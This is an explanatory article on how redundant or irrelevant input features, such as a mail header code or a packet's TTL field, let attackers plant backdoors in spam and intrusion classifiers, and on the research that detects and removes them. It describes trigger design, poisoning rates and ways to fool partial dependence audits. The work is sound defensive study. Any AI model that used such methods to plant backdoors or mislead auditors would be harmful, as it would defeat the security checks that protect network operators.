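# Shortcut learning from redundant features: why giving a classifier every available input can increase its exposure to backdoors

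## What are redundant features, shortcuts and backdoors?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, using a rule it has learned from labelled examples. Sometimes the rule works on those examples for the wrong reasons, and researchers call the tendency to learn such rules shortcut learning. A backdoor is a related fault that an attacker creates on purpose. The classifier behaves normally until an input contains a hidden signal, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Both faults depend on what data the classifier can read. Designers often let it read all the data they have, since adding another column takes little effort. Most of the experiments relevant to this practice involve detectors of malware and network intrusions.

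A small invented case makes the vocabulary easier. An office trains a spam filter on 10,000 old messages, half labelled spam and half labelled legitimate. The filter reads the words of each message, the sender, the time of sending, and a mail-program code, which is a number that the sender's software writes into the header. Each measured input of this kind is a *feature*. (Strictly, every word is a feature of its own, but it does no harm here to treat the wording as one.)

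### Four properties of a feature

Suppose the wording of each message in the office's mail determines its label, because spam contains sales phrases and legitimate mail does not. The sender is also correlated with the label, because a handful of bulk-mailing firms send all the spam. But once the wording is known, the sender adds no information about the label. The sender is then a *redundant feature*, meaning that other features already contain its information about the label.

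Redundancy can be defined exactly using mutual information. Write $I(X;Y)$ for the information that feature $X$ carries about label $Y$, which is zero when the two are independent. $X$ is redundant when $I(X;Y) > 0$ but $I(X;Y \mid R) = 0$, where $R$ stands for all the remaining features. Whether a feature is redundant therefore depends on which other features are present. If two columns are copies of each other, each is redundant while the other remains, but deleting one can make the other necessary. For this reason, *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy* (Yu and Liu, 2004) treats redundancy as a separate step in *feature selection*, the choice, by an expert or an algorithm, of which features a model may read. The paper shows that testing each feature for relevance is not enough when there are many features.

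Features can also look redundant without being so. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, drew two features independently from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for one class and +1 for the other. Each feature separates the classes equally well, so one of them seems redundant. But averaging the two reduces the standard deviation within each class by a factor of √2 without moving the centres. With a cut-off at zero, one feature misclassifies about 16% of examples and the average misclassifies about 8%. This gain disappears only when the two features are perfectly correlated within each class.

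The mail-program code is an *irrelevant feature*, which means it carries no information about the label in clean data, either alone or combined with other features. Every message in the office's clean mail has the code 12, whoever sent it.

The time of sending does correlate with the label, because the office took its legitimate mail from an archive of mail sent during working hours and its spam from a trap mailbox that collected junk at night. This makes it a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Spambase, a real set of 4,601 emails from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, drew its legitimate messages from people's filed work and personal mail, so the word "george" and the area code "650" indicate that a message is not spam. These features help a personal filter, but for a general one, the repository's description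 advises hiding such features from the classifier or collecting legitimate mail much more widely. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on what the filter is for.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses spurious features, works on the training data and fails when conditions change. For example, an office's spam filter might learn to treat any email sent at night as spam, which would work until a colleague moved to Singapore and began sending legitimate email during the office's night. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) cites medical classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality instead of signs of disease.

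The sender controls most of an email's features. According to Debian's *forgeries* manual page, the sender can set almost everything in a message, including the return address. The sender's domain is somewhat better protected. Portland State University's *Email Security* course page describes SPF, by which a domain lists the servers allowed to send its mail, and DKIM, by which the sending server signs the body and some of the headers. SPF checks the envelope sender, though, not the "From" line that the reader sees. Some features are also easier for a spammer to give up than others. A spammer can write any words, but removing the sales pitch would defeat the purpose of the email, whereas changing the mail-program code would not affect it.

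| Feature | Redundant | Irrelevant | Spurious | Easy for an attacker to set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | no | no | no | yes, at the cost of the message |
| Sender | yes | no | no | partly |
| Time of sending | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mail-program code | no | yes | not in clean data | yes |

The time of sending has three of the properties, since the words already provide any information it gives about the label. An attacker can change only the entry "not in clean data" in the last row.

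An *unused direction* is a way of changing the inputs that rarely or never occurs in clean data, such as moving the mail-program code away from 12. Redundancy also creates unused directions, because when two features always rise and fall together, clean data contain no examples of one rising alone. In a second construction by Guyon and Elisseeff, two nearly identical features had a within-class standard deviation of √2 in the direction where they agree and only 0.1 in the direction where they differ.

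### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*Poisoning* is tampering with training data, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of examples altered. Spam filters are unusually exposed to poisoning because strangers write the messages they train on. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes how an attacker's messages can enter the training data. An organisation that retrains on all its mail will include them, and one that labels messages by hand will still include them, correctly labelled as spam. Even if an organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, an attacker may be able to write messages that the filter misclassifies.

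Suppose the attacker in the office example also controls a stolen staff account, and the office trusts its staff's "not spam" labels. The attacker sends 100 ordinary sales messages with the mail-program code set to 88, varying the sender and the hour, and uses the stolen account to mark them all as "not spam". If these are 100 of the 10,000 training messages, the poisoning rate is 1%.

The filter now has to fit 100 messages that are worded like spam but labelled legitimate. The code, which carried no information in the clean data, has become the only feature that separates these messages from correctly labelled spam. The filter can fit them with a rule such as "code 88 means legitimate" without affecting how it fits the other messages. If it learns that rule, it has a *backdoor*, which is learned behaviour that gives the attacker's chosen output when a *trigger* is present and is otherwise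 normal. The trigger is the set of feature values that activates the backdoor, here the single value 88.

The stolen account makes the attack easier, but the attacker could do without it. They could send harmless notices with code 88 and let the staff correctly label them as legitimate, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. The words in these notices already explain the labels, so the code is redundant and the filter has less need of it. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker. Whether the filter learns to use the code anyway depends on which features training favours.

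Nelson and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who could write any message body but not the headers, and whose messages the victim always trained on as spam. This attacker could not use the code 88 trick. They described the labelling rule as a restriction on their experiments and noted that mail labelled legitimate could enable stronger attacks that place spam in the inbox. Vassilev and colleagues record several large-scale attempts around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would pass.

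### Why good accuracy does not reveal it

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose the office tests on 1,000 fresh messages, and an untampered filter gets 981 right while the backdoored one gets 980. That difference is too small to justify rejecting the filter. None of the test messages contains the code 88, so the test doesn't show how the filter responds to it. More generally, if a trigger appears in a share *q* of normal inputs, the behaviour it sets off can change measured accuracy by at most *q*. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that hardly ever occurs in normal inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues treat this rarity as a condition of an effective attack.

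Testing can even favour the backdoored filter. If the office sets aside 1,000 test messages from the poisoned collection, about ten of them will be the attacker's, with false labels. The backdoored filter reproduces those labels, so it scores about one percentage point higher than a clean filter that classifies the ten messages correctly.

The backdoor shows only when the input contains the trigger. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Suppose the filter lets through 4 of 200 new spam messages, but lets through 190 when the code in all of them is set to 88. The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%, compared with 2% without the trigger. The measurement should exclude legitimate mail, which would pass anyway and inflate the rate.

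Real backdoors behave much like this. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a traffic-sign classifier to respond to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. It recognised the trigger reliably and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Cruder poisoning is easier to notice. When Nelson and colleagues filled spam messages with dictionary words, 101 of them in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The imaginary attacker also had about 1% of the training data to work with, but the victim would not notice that attack as quickly.

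A backdoor also differs from *evasion*, which means changing an input after training so that an untampered model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might misspell "prize" to get a message past a filter. Gu and colleagues compared the weaknesses that evasion exploits to ordinary bugs, whereas an attacker adds a backdoor deliberately. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if evasion were solved, because neural networks are designed to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially. Evasion requires control of the input at the time of use, while backdoor poisoning, in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, requires control of both training data and later inputs. A feature is therefore a practical trigger only if the attacker can set it in both.

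### Who trains the model

So far, the office has trained its own filter on data that an attacker altered. This threat model is called *data poisoning*. The attacker controls some of the training examples, and perhaps their labels, but nothing else.

In the other threat model, the *supplied model*, the attacker supplies a finished classifier. Gu and colleagues described a user who sends a network's design and training data to an outside trainer and gets back the learned parameters. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target $a^*$. The trainer can poison the data, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand, as long as the model reaches that target. A user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it is in a similar position. A backdoor planted in a classifier of US traffic signs survived retraining on Swedish ones, and accuracy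 fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

Defenders can use feature selection only against data poisoning. The office can delete the mail-program code before training, so that nothing the attacker wrote in that field reaches the filter. A finished model's inputs are already fixed. Its owner can still overwrite a field before the model reads it, but this changes the incoming data and leaves the learned behaviour in place. A customer who commissions a model can ask for a field to be left out before training, but a dishonest trainer may build the trigger from the remaining fields.

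Auditing, meaning a search for signs of a backdoor, is possible in both cases. A defender who holds the training data can look for suspicious examples. With only the model, a defender can try to reconstruct a trigger from its responses, or compare its internal workings with those of clean models. Vassilev and colleagues caution that researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns, and that some of the data-cleaning methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

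### A trigger as a feature with a manufactured correlation

Spurious features resemble backdoor triggers, and Steinmann and colleagues formalize the resemblance. A task maps a set of input features $F_{input}$ to a set of target features $F_{target}$, such as the label. Some of the inputs, $F_{relevant}$, are relevant to solving the task as intended. A function $c(f_i, f_j)$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly two features correlate in the data. Any correlation between the target and an input outside $F_{relevant}$ is spurious, however strong, and a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a shortcut.

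Such correlations have two origins. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others arise because the collected data are a distorted sample of the world, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature. Poisoning is a deliberate distortion of the sample. The attacker adds a trigger to the inputs, an adversarial feature $f_{adv}$ whose correlation with the target, $c(f_{adv}, f_{target})$, is absent from the undistorted distribution.

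In the office example, the added feature is "the code equals 88". The column already existed, but the attacker supplied the value and its link to the label. The correlation can be small. If 100 of 10,000 messages are poisoned and the labels are evenly split, the Pearson correlation between "code 88" and "legitimate" is only about 0.10, even though every message with that code is labeled legitimate. Someone screening the columns for strong correlations could easily miss it.

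This account fits data poisoning better than the case of a supplied model, since a trainer who writes parameters by hand needs no correlation in any dataset. For data poisoning, it suggests that defences against accidental shortcuts might also work against planted ones, and vice versa. This idea is fairly new. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) notes that a 2021 paper mentioned the connection in passing, and uses it to build a defence for text classifiers. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still found only a few studies that approached backdoors this way.

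The attacker used the mail-program code to backdoor the office's filter, which never needed that code. Does giving a classifier every available input, including inputs that don't improve its accuracy on clean data, make it easier to backdoor in general? Where it does, does removing the surplus features reduce the danger enough to justify the drawbacks of removing them?

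## How did a spare packet field become a backdoor?

The time-to-live (TTL) counter in every internet packet is a close counterpart to the office's mail-program code. It describes nothing about the packet's contents, and the sender can change it at will. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) used this counter to plant backdoors in two kinds of intrusion detector. They concluded that designers should not give a classifier every possible feature and leave it to learn which ones matter.

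### A counter that rarely varies

The time-to-live (TTL) field stops packets from circulating forever in a routing loop. Under the original specification, *Internet Protocol* (1981), the sender sets the value, devices along the route reduce it, and the network destroys any packet whose value reaches zero. The field has eight bits, so its highest value is 255. Its official unit is the second, but a later rule, reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*, requires every router to subtract at least one however fast it forwards the packet, so in practice TTL counts hops.

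Operating systems start the TTL count from a few fixed values, the most common of which are 64 for Linux, 128 for Windows and 255 for Cisco equipment (Zander, Armitage and Branch, *Dynamics of the IP Time To Live Field in Internet Traffic Flows*). A packet that arrives with a TTL of 62 has probably left a Linux machine and passed through two routers. An attacker can pick a different starting value, and the attack will still work as long as the value is high enough for the packet to reach the target.

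Intrusion detectors often classify whole flows. A flow is a sequence of packets with the same addresses, ports and protocol, such as a single download. Its packets normally come from one machine by one route, so they arrive with the same TTL, and the standard deviation of TTL within the flow is zero. Bachl and colleagues checked this in two public datasets. In UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, TTL varied in only 7 of more than 2 million flows. In CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, it varied in 965 of more than 2.3 million, or about 1 in 2,400. TTL variation within a flow is therefore an unused direction in both datasets.

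Real traffic is less uniform. Zander and colleagues examined seven traces recorded between 2000 and 2006, counting only flows with at least four packets and averaging at least one packet per second. TTL changed during about 2–6% of flows in six of the traces and 17% of flows at a New Zealand exchange point. Firewalls and proxies caused many of the changes by sending some packets on a machine's behalf with a different starting TTL. In many other flows, the first packet's TTL was one lower than the rest, possibly because some switches route only the first packet in full. The two intrusion datasets come from controlled test networks, which probably contain less of this equipment.

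### The 2019 attack

Bachl and colleagues imagined a security company that sells a trained detector with a backdoor in it, perhaps for profit or on behalf of a government. But the researchers planted the backdoor through the training data, so an outsider who could tamper with that data could do the same.

They started with a standard set of flow features: protocol, duration, number of packets, total bytes, statistics on packet length and the time between packets, and counts of packets with particular TCP flags (control bits that open, close and manage a connection). They then added the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of TTL, because TTL looked like a good channel for a backdoor. Their plots also include mean TTL.

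The trigger changes the TTL of an attack flow's first packet, adding one if it is below 128 and subtracting one if it is above. If all ten packets of a flow would otherwise arrive with a TTL of 62, the first now arrives with 63. This raises the maximum TTL to 63, the mean to 62.1 and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.3, but leaves the packets' contents, sizes and timing unchanged. A detector whose training data includes marked attacks labelled as normal traffic can learn that a flow with varying TTL is harmless.

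They trained two detectors on each dataset. One was a random forest of 100 decision trees, each of which sorts a flow by a series of threshold tests. The other was a neural network with five layers of 512 neurons. All four detectors acquired the backdoor:

| | UNSW-NB15, forest | UNSW-NB15, network | CIC-IDS-2017, forest | CIC-IDS-2017, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
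| Share of ordinary attacks detected | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Backdoor accuracy | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Backdoor accuracy here corresponds to the attack success rate. The trigger's effect is clearest on CIC-IDS-2017, where the network missed fewer than 1% of ordinary attacks but all of those with the trigger. On UNSW-NB15, it missed 17% of attacks even without the trigger, but its clean accuracy was still 0.989 because most of the traffic is harmless.

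Bachl and colleagues don't report the poisoning rate, so their experiment can't show how little tampering would have been enough. They also don't give scores for clean detectors alongside those for the backdoored ones. They support their claim that the backdoor didn't reduce performance by noting that their figures agree with earlier work.

### What plots of the model's behaviour revealed

A test on clean traffic would not expose these backdoors. Bachl and colleagues instead plotted how the detectors' output depended on one feature at a time. The simpler of their two methods is the partial dependence plot. Let $f(X)$ be the detector's output for a flow with features $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, where 0 means normal and 1 means attack. The partial dependence on feature $i$ at the value $w$ is

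$$PDP_i(w) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[f(X_1, \ldots, X_{i-1}, w, X_{i+1}, \ldots, X_n)\right].$$

To estimate it, an analyst sets feature $i$ to $w$ in every flow of a recorded set, runs the detector on the altered flows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for many values of $w$ gives a curve.

The office's backdoored spam filter, for example, missed 4 of 200 spam messages with the usual code, 12, and 190 of 200 with code 88. If half of all messages are spam, and the filter outputs 1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail and makes no mistakes on legitimate mail, its average output is 0.49 when every message has code 12 and 0.025 when every message has code 88. The size of this drop depends on how common spam is. If only 3% of messages were spam, the average could fall by no more than 0.03, and an analyst would do better to average over the spam alone.

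Partial dependence has a well-known weakness when features are related. Overwriting the standard deviation of TTL with 0.3 while leaving the maximum equal to the minimum describes a flow that cannot exist, and nothing in the training data determines how a detector responds to it. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects plots to avoid such extrapolation. These use only flows whose value of the feature is already close to $w$, measure how the output changes when that value moves slightly, and add up the changes along the axis:

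$$\frac{d}{dw}ALE_i(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_i} \,\middle|\, X_i = w\right].$$

Bachl and colleagues estimated each average from the ten nearest flows and shifted the finished curve so that its mean was zero.

For the neural network trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the partial dependence curve had a notch at certain low values of the standard deviation of TTL, where the detector's output fell sharply towards "normal". TTL hardly ever varies within a flow, so this feature should have almost no influence, and the notch is a reason to suspect a backdoor.

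Restricting this search to realistic inputs can make it less effective, because an attacker deliberately puts the trigger where clean data are scarce. Only seven flows in UNSW-NB15 have a varying TTL, so the ten flows nearest to any non-zero standard deviation must include at least three with a constant TTL, which contain little information about how the detector responds to the trigger. A better compromise might be to alter the first packet of each test flow and recompute all the TTL statistics together, which would produce rare but possible inputs.

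A dishonest supplier can also make a model behave well on impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied other explanation methods that query detectors with rule-breaking inputs, such as flows whose mean exceeds their maximum. They prove that two models can respond identically to every query within the rules and still receive different explanations. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) uses this gap to manipulate partial dependence plots. Its algorithm trains a second classifier to recognise the artificial inputs, and switches the model's output to a preset value whenever one appears. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, manipulated the curves by altering the data instead. So a notch is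 a good reason to investigate a supplied detector, but a flat curve is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

The plots also showed that both the forest and the network trained on CIC-IDS-2017 clearly depended on the mean TTL of incoming packets, a dependence the researchers had not planted. Bachl and colleagues traced it to a difference in TTL values between attack and normal traffic, which is present in both datasets. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, later found that TTL in UNSW-NB15 appears to identify operating systems, and that the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from those that received normal traffic. The protocol and TTL features alone separate the two classes with 98% accuracy. A detector can therefore score well by, in effect, memorising which machine sent a flow, as *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical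 ML* (2026) describes.

A strange curve therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. Bachl and colleagues considered the origin secondary, because an attacker could use either kind of pattern to disguise an attack. But the origin does matter to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in a neural network trained on a later dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They ranked features by the smallest change to each that would make most attacks pass as normal. When they poisoned the rate of returning packets, that feature ranked only 21st, behind features they had left alone. It rose to the top once they compared the detector with a second one trained on a small set of trusted data.

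### Attempts to remove the backdoor

A customer who could buy a different detector would only need to find the backdoor. Bachl and colleagues also tried to repair their backdoored detectors, using a validation set of clean flows a quarter the size of the training set.

Bachl and colleagues first tried to remove the backdoor from the neural network by pruning, which disables neurons. An established defence for image classifiers prunes the neurons that are least active on clean data first, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. The researchers pruned across all layers, in the last layer alone and in the first layer alone. None of this removed the backdoor, and heavy pruning reduced accuracy on clean traffic. They then counted how often each neuron was active instead of how strongly, checked whether the training technique dropout was to blame, and reversed the backdoor so that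 it made normal traffic look like an attack. Pruning still didn't remove the backdoor in any of these tests.

The measurements suggest why. If the network had separate backdoor neurons, each neuron's activity would correlate with the trigger either almost perfectly or hardly at all. Many of the correlations fell in between, so most neurons apparently helped with both normal classification and the backdoor. The neurons used least on clean data were also not the ones that responded most to the trigger.

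The next method was fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data in the hope that the network will forget the backdoor. It weakened the backdoor a little but took more computation than training a new detector from scratch. In slides about the same work, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2020) called the method "unusably slow". They also tried many ways of combining pruning with fine-tuning. Only pruning part of the first layer noticeably weakened the backdoor after one round of fine-tuning, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They suspected that it worked there because their trigger was so simple, and did not consider it reliable.

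Spelter and colleagues had more success with pruning followed by fine-tuning in 2026. When they poisoned 0.002% of the training data, their trigger disguised password-guessing attacks 79% of the time, and the repair cut this to 1%. With 0.01% poisoned, the rate fell from 100% to 1%, but with 0.005% poisoned, 26% of the triggered attacks still got through after the repair. The method may have worked better because Spelter and colleagues first identified the trigger and then disabled the neurons that responded to it, whereas the 2019 team disabled neurons that clean traffic seldom activated. But the datasets, triggers and networks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

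Random forests allow a more direct repair. Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, which assigns a class. A backdoored tree might contain the test "is the standard deviation of TTL above zero?", with a leaf marked "normal" on the "yes" side. If no flow in the validation set reaches that leaf, the defender can remove it. This also removes the test, so flows that would have reached the leaf follow the other branch instead.

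Bachl and colleagues cut the least-used leaves first. In a refined version, they cut only leaves marked "normal", since an attacker usually wants attacks to look harmless. Among equally unused leaves, they cut those nearer the top of the tree first, since a hand-made trigger should need few tests. On UNSW-NB15, this brought backdoor accuracy close to zero. Clean accuracy stayed well above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed, and the method still worked when the validation set was reduced to 1%.

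On CIC-IDS-2017, however, about 30% of the marked attacks still passed. Bachl and colleagues attributed this to the ordinary flows in that dataset whose TTL varies. These flows can reach the same leaves as the marked attacks, so those leaves no longer appear unused. This explanation is plausible because a validation set containing a sixth of each dataset's flows would include about 160 flows with varying TTL for CIC-IDS-2017 and about one for UNSW-NB15.

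If the explanation is right, pruning would probably work less well on the traffic that Zander and colleagues recorded, where varying TTL was at least 40 times as common as in CIC-IDS-2017. Such traffic would also cause difficulty for the attacker, because some genuine attacks would have a varying TTL by chance. The backdoored detector would miss these attacks or, if enough of them appeared in training with correct labels, might learn the backdoor less reliably.

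### One TTL value is enough

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, also used TTL, but with a different trigger. They assumed that an attacker poisons the training data, for example by uploading an altered dataset to a popular website. Their detector was a small neural network with 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. It classified about 1.9 million flow summaries from a simulated office network, roughly 3% of which were malicious.

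These summaries include the highest and lowest TTL in each flow. In the clean data, the highest value was always 62, 63 or 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the flows, half of them malicious, and relabelled the malicious ones as normal. An attacker two hops away could produce this value by sending a packet with a TTL of 68. An arriving TTL of 66 would probably be rare on real networks too, unlike a small variation within a flow. A packet that started at 128 would have to pass through 62 routers to reach that value.

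The trigger reduced the detector's accuracy on malicious traffic from 91.34% to 5.19%. In a second experiment, the researchers also set the lowest TTL to 61, and accuracy on malicious traffic fell from 90.91% to zero. Because so few of the test flows were malicious, overall accuracy fell only from 99.29% to 97.79% when every flow carried the single-feature trigger.

Høyheim and colleagues looked for the backdoor by calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision. Their network used a common type of neuron that outputs its weighted sum of inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any particular flow, the neurons at zero drop out of the calculation, and the connections that remain are what the researchers call active paths. Along these paths the network only multiplies and adds, so its raw score for flow $i$ is a linear function of the features. The contribution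 of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij} x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is the slope of the raw score with respect to it. Suppose a feature feeds two hidden neurons with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the output with weights −3 and 4. If both neurons are active, the slope is 2 × (−3) + (−1) × 4 = −10. If only the neuron with the incoming weight of 2 is active, the slope is −6. The same feature can therefore matter more in some flows than in others.

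The method rests on the assumption that a trigger drives the network along similar paths each time, so triggered flows have similar feature contributions. The researchers took the flows that the detector had classified as normal, compressed their contributions into fewer dimensions, and ran a clustering algorithm, which produced two clusters. The feature whose average contribution differed most between the clusters was the highest TTL. Its value was 66 in all 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster, but in only three of the roughly 38,600 flows in the larger one.

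The two-feature trigger was harder to separate. Both TTL features still stood out, but each one's contribution was less conspicuous, and 430 of the 3,573 triggered flows (12%) fell into the larger cluster. Høyheim and colleagues warned that their method might be less robust against triggers spread over several features.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers listed the paths that the suspicious cluster used more than 50 times. On those paths, they zeroed the weights connecting the TTL features to the first hidden layer, which required no further training. The table gives the share of malicious flows that the detector classified correctly.

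| Trigger | Before removal, clean | Before removal, triggered | After removal, clean | After removal, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TTL = 66 | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Highest TTL = 66 and lowest TTL = 61 | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

In effect, the repair partly removes the TTL features after training. It lowered accuracy on clean malicious traffic by at most 0.43 percentage points, which suggests that the removed connections were mostly unnecessary for detection.

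The defence needs data in which the trigger occurs often enough to form a cluster, so it suits a victim who still has the poisoned training set but is of little help to someone who has only downloaded a finished model. It also cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or correlated features, so Høyheim and colleagues leave that judgement to an analyst who knows the field. They tested it on one simulated dataset, with backdoors they had planted themselves, and did not compare it with other defences.

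Other attacks may not produce such neat groups. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) inserted bursts of extra packets into traffic, which changed the flow statistics indirectly. Their clean-label attack needed to poison at most 1% of the training data. An older clustering method, which groups inputs by the activity of the network's last hidden layer, had difficulty finding the poisoned data. Høyheim and colleagues instead group inputs by the contributions of their features, but have not tried their method on this kind of attack.

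### How far the 2019 advice holds

As with the office's mail-program code, removing TTL before training fully protects against a trigger in that field, because the detector then receives the same inputs with or without the trigger.

The removal has to be thorough, though. Bachl and colleagues wrote that their backdoor was possible only because the detector had several TTL features. Their own plot casts some doubt on this, since the network's output dropped when only the TTL standard deviation changed. The attack by Høyheim and colleagues shows that a single TTL feature can be enough when the trigger is an unusual value rather than variation within the flow. A designer who kept only the highest TTL to have fewer features would still be exposed.

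The broader advice, to avoid supplying all possible features, goes beyond what the experiment tested. Bachl and colleagues added TTL because it seemed suitable for a backdoor, and then showed that it was. Neither they nor Høyheim and colleagues, who used 121 inputs throughout, compared attack success rates between detectors trained on larger and smaller feature sets at the same poisoning rate. The two studies show that a feature the detector hardly needs can carry a backdoor, but not that a detector with 121 features is easier to backdoor than one with 40.

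If TTL were missing, an attacker could use other features. Spelter and colleagues planted effective triggers in the duration of a flow and the gaps between its packets. Triggers in some timing features succeeded almost every time, even at very low poisoning rates. The standard feature set that Bachl and colleagues started from already included flow duration and statistics of the gaps. Removing every feature that an attacker can influence would leave a flow-based detector with very little input.

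Unnecessary features can also be hard to identify. The standard deviation of TTL is nearly constant in clean data, so a designer could easily see that it adds nothing, but other TTL features look valuable. On UNSW-NB15, *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2021) found that three feature selection algorithms all ranked a TTL feature first, and that one TTL feature alone performed almost as well as the full set of 38. A designer who tried to follow the 2019 advice by keeping only the most predictive features would have kept TTL.

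## Why does training favour a shortcut when better features are present?

The intrusion detectors that Bachl and colleagues trained came to rely on mean TTL without anyone planting that dependence, although they also had packet sizes and timing, which describe the traffic itself. A training algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training examples, using any feature that helps, and it has no information about which features a person would consider relevant. The model comes to rely first on the features that reduce the error quickly, and it may never rely as much on the others.

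### Any predictive feature lowers the loss

The quantity that training reduces is the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Code the label $y$ as +1 or −1, and let $h$ be the model's raw score, which is positive when the model predicts +1. A common choice for two classes is the logistic loss,

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-yh}\right).$$

The product $yh$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct and whose size grows with the model's confidence. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Features affect the loss only through the margin, so if the wording of an email and its time of sending raise the margin by the same amount, training does not favour the wording.

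Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed how far this indifference goes. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small deliberate change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. To isolate features that are both useful and non-robust, they altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, almost imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat".

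A network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, the researchers gave all the pictures in any given class the same wrong label, so that the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint patterns must contain real information about the classes, and a network will learn them even when more visible features are available.

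A non-robust feature of this kind still works on new photographs and fails only when someone interferes with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) covers more ordinary failures, which occur when conditions change, and takes most of its examples from computer vision. The distinction between interference and changing conditions matters less for malware and intrusion detectors, because attackers change the conditions on purpose.

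### A worked example with two features

Training can favour a spurious feature even when a better one is present, which indifference between them would not explain. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when this happens. Their model has a core feature of strength $b_c$, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature of strength $b_s$, which matches it in a share $a$ of the training examples. They derive the condition for very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation, but a linear model is enough to show how it arises.

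In a linear model, a feature's strength is the square of its numerical size. The two inputs are

$$x_c = \sqrt{b_c}\,y, \qquad x_s = \sqrt{b_s}\,s,$$

where $s$ equals $y$ in a share $a$ of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. The score is $h = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and both weights start at zero.

At the start every margin is zero, and the loss on each example falls by half a unit for each unit of margin gained. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore changes each weight at a rate equal to half the average of $y$ times the input. For the core feature, this is $\sqrt{b_c}/2$. For the spurious feature, the examples that disagree cancel some of those that agree, which leaves $\sqrt{b_s}\,(2a-1)/2$. Multiplying each weight by the size of its input gives the speed at which each feature's contribution to the score grows:

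$$\frac{b_c}{2} \quad \text{for the core feature}, \qquad \frac{b_s(2a-1)}{2} \quad \text{for the spurious one}.$$

The shortcut takes the lead when $b_s(2a-1) > b_c$.

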